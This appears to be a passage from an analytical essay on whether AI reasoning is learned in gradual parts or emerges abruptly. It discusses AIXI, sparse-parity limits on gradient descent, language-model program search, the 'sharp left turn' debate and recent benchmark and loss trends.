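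AIXI is a compact description of general reasoning. Its mathematical definition, which fits on a few lines, describes an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives shorter ones more weight, and plans accordingly. Running it would take unlimited computing power, and approximations to it haven't produced anything like general intelligence. So a core can be compact and complete and still be useless without efficient methods for applying it. If most of the skill of reasoning lies in those methods, there may be a great many of them, and a system could learn them one at a time.

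These results don't rule out an efficient core that is also compact. Probability theory follows from a few axioms, and supporters of a compact core reasonably point out that any system that draws sound conclusions from uncertain evidence must roughly obey them. But a system can obey the axioms more or less closely, and obeying them more closely usually helps. Probability theory is therefore better evidence that the core is compact than that it is useless until complete.

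### What would count as a part of reasoning

Most of the argument therefore depends on whether a partly learned reasoning algorithm is useful. To compare reasoning to a staircase, we have to name the parts of reasoning. These plausibly include keeping track of an intermediate result, applying a familiar rule to an unfamiliar name, splitting a problem into smaller ones, and noticing that an answer contradicts something earlier. In a staircase, a part has to both lower the loss before the rest is learned and make a later part easier to find.

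These candidates probably meet the first condition. A model that can treat a made-up word as the name of a variable will predict algebra exercises better, even if it can't plan. A model that can detect contradictions will predict the next line of an argument better, even if it can't construct an argument itself. The training text contains problems of every length and difficulty, so some incomplete versions of reasoning very likely help with some of them.

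The second condition is harder to establish. Language models learn skills in a stable order, but that doesn't show whether the condition holds. One test would be to remove a skill from ordinary text and see what models then fail to learn, but nobody knows how to do this for a skill as widespread as tracking an intermediate result.

People who regard generality as all-or-nothing can reply that these candidates are ready-made methods, not parts of the core, which is whatever invents new methods. A large enough collection of ready-made methods might pass most tests without the core, so steady improvement on tests wouldn't be evidence for or against a core. This reply is coherent, but it makes the claim hard to test. A new game may resemble games the model already knows, so success at it doesn't prove that the model has a core. A test that requires founding a new science is too hard, since most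 humans would fail it as well.

In 2023, supporters of this view took the absence of scientific breakthroughs by language models as some evidence that the core was missing. They can no longer do so, because in 2026 OpenAI's AI found a faster way to multiply matrices, a problem mathematicians had worked on for decades. Shpilka has given an outside account of the method. Supporters now have to conclude either that the core has already formed, less dramatically than the theory suggested and without a moment that everyone recognised as its arrival, or that ready-made methods can achieve much more without it than they thought.

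Some kinds of thinking may still be close to a parity. The result of a long mental calculation can depend on every step, with no visible output until the end, and parts of human thought may work this way without people being aware of the steps. A model that learned only from the results would face a large leap. In practice, people write down many such steps, which gives a model the partial products that make a parity easy to learn. Thinking that nobody writes down is more worrying for the view that everything has useful parts.

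A long chain of steps is also easy to mistake for a parity. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the answer is right only if every step is. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Unlike in a parity, each improvement in step accuracy raises the success rate, but the early improvements are hard to see on a test of final answers.

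Whether reasoning is like a parity also depends partly on the data, just as a parity gains useful parts when its inputs are biased. A model might learn a core of reasoning part by part from varied text but never find it if it saw only hard problems and their final answers.

### Solving a parity by reasoning

The limits on gradient descent apply to training on examples, not to everything a trained model can do. An advanced language model given labelled strings of bits in its prompt might recognise that the problem amounts to a system of linear equations and solve it by Gaussian elimination, finding the hidden set without any change to its weights. It could do this because it was trained on a lot of mathematics, which is a much richer source than a list of bits and labels.

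Singhal and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They gave a pretrained language model labelled examples and asked it to write short programs that might produce the labels. A separate procedure ran each program on examples that the model hadn't seen and kept the program with the fewest errors. The tasks included variants of parity, recognising palindromes and balanced brackets, and deciding whether a number is prime. With 200 labelled examples, the method often recovered the exact rule, and many of the programs also worked on much longer inputs. Transformers trained on the same examples by SGD often fitted those examples but did not reliably generalise.

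They also prove a lower bound for SGD on parities when each example's gradient is stored with limited precision. For 50 hidden bits out of 100 and 16-bit precision, the bound is about 5 billion fresh examples, ignoring constants, while Gaussian elimination needs slightly more than 100.

The language model makes good guesses more likely. If it proposes the right program once in 100 attempts, about 100 attempts are enough, compared with 10²¹ for a blind search over ten-character programs. This works only for rules that resemble something the model has learned. It may well propose parity, a standard idea in computer science, but it cannot guess which ten positions out of 100 somebody picked at random and would have to calculate them.

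In one recorded search on the prime-number task, the model first tried simple rules about digits, which failed. It then tried rules based on remainders, which were right on most of the training examples, and finally wrote a standard primality test that matched every label. Partial progress is possible on this task because ruling out multiples of small numbers already improves the predictions. Reasoning can also follow a staircase when the problem has one, and on a parity it can use a known algorithm instead.

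*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) describes an attempt to train transformers to learn parities from examples in a prompt. Each prompt contained examples of a parity of two bits out of ten, with a different hidden pair each time, and the transformer had to predict the label of the next string. It made no progress, and its gradients fell close to zero after a few iterations. Ordinary feedforward networks trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples reached nearly perfect accuracy. The paper leaves the reason for the transformers' failure as an open problem. In these experiments, networks easily learned a single small parity, but transformers did not learn a general method for parities from parities alone. A model trained on text, by contrast, can pick up such a method from textbooks.

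Both sides can use this. Those who expect learning in parts can point out that gradient descent found the ability to reason about unfamiliar rules, presumably by way of simpler abilities, and that this ability improves gradually. Those who expect a jump can reply that once the ability is good enough, a model can work out many rules that training could never have taught it. These rules would become available at around the same time, with no plateau for each and no long training run in which to notice them. This reply considerably limits the argument for learning in parts, because even a model whose weights were learned entirely through useful parts could work out rules without going through such parts.

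*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate that Soares started, covers the disagreement over whether capabilities or good behaviour will generalise further. It traces part of this disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems are and how much humans supervise them. The theory of sparse parity describes the supervised end of this range, where a fixed procedure adjusts the weights on labelled examples. It gives no bound for a system that chooses its own problems, works on them for a long time and keeps what it learns.

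### What recent trends can show

If a core of reasoning had suddenly formed in recent models, it might show up in measures of their progress. The pace of that progress has changed several times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering.

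nostalgebraist (2024) breaks the index down by company in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Progress became about twice as fast at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. It was roughly linear at each company before and after the change. One explanation is that the companies began large-scale training on reasoning at different times. If so, the change came from a new training method rather than from a threshold that models cross by themselves.

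Larger changes have followed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same held-out code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes a jump in the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, well above the earlier trend. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and has not published the details.

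These trends look more like changes of slope, with an occasional jump, than like a long flat stretch followed by sudden success. But they are weak evidence against a hidden core because each point is a different model. A curve through successive releases reflects new methods, more data and larger runs, and it can't show whether any one model acquired reasoning gradually or abruptly during training. As Kaplan notes, the pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it also wouldn't show an abrupt change at that stage.

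Soares writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He doesn't specify the thresholds and writes that he hopes to recognise them when he sees them, so the trends can't yet count as a failed prediction.
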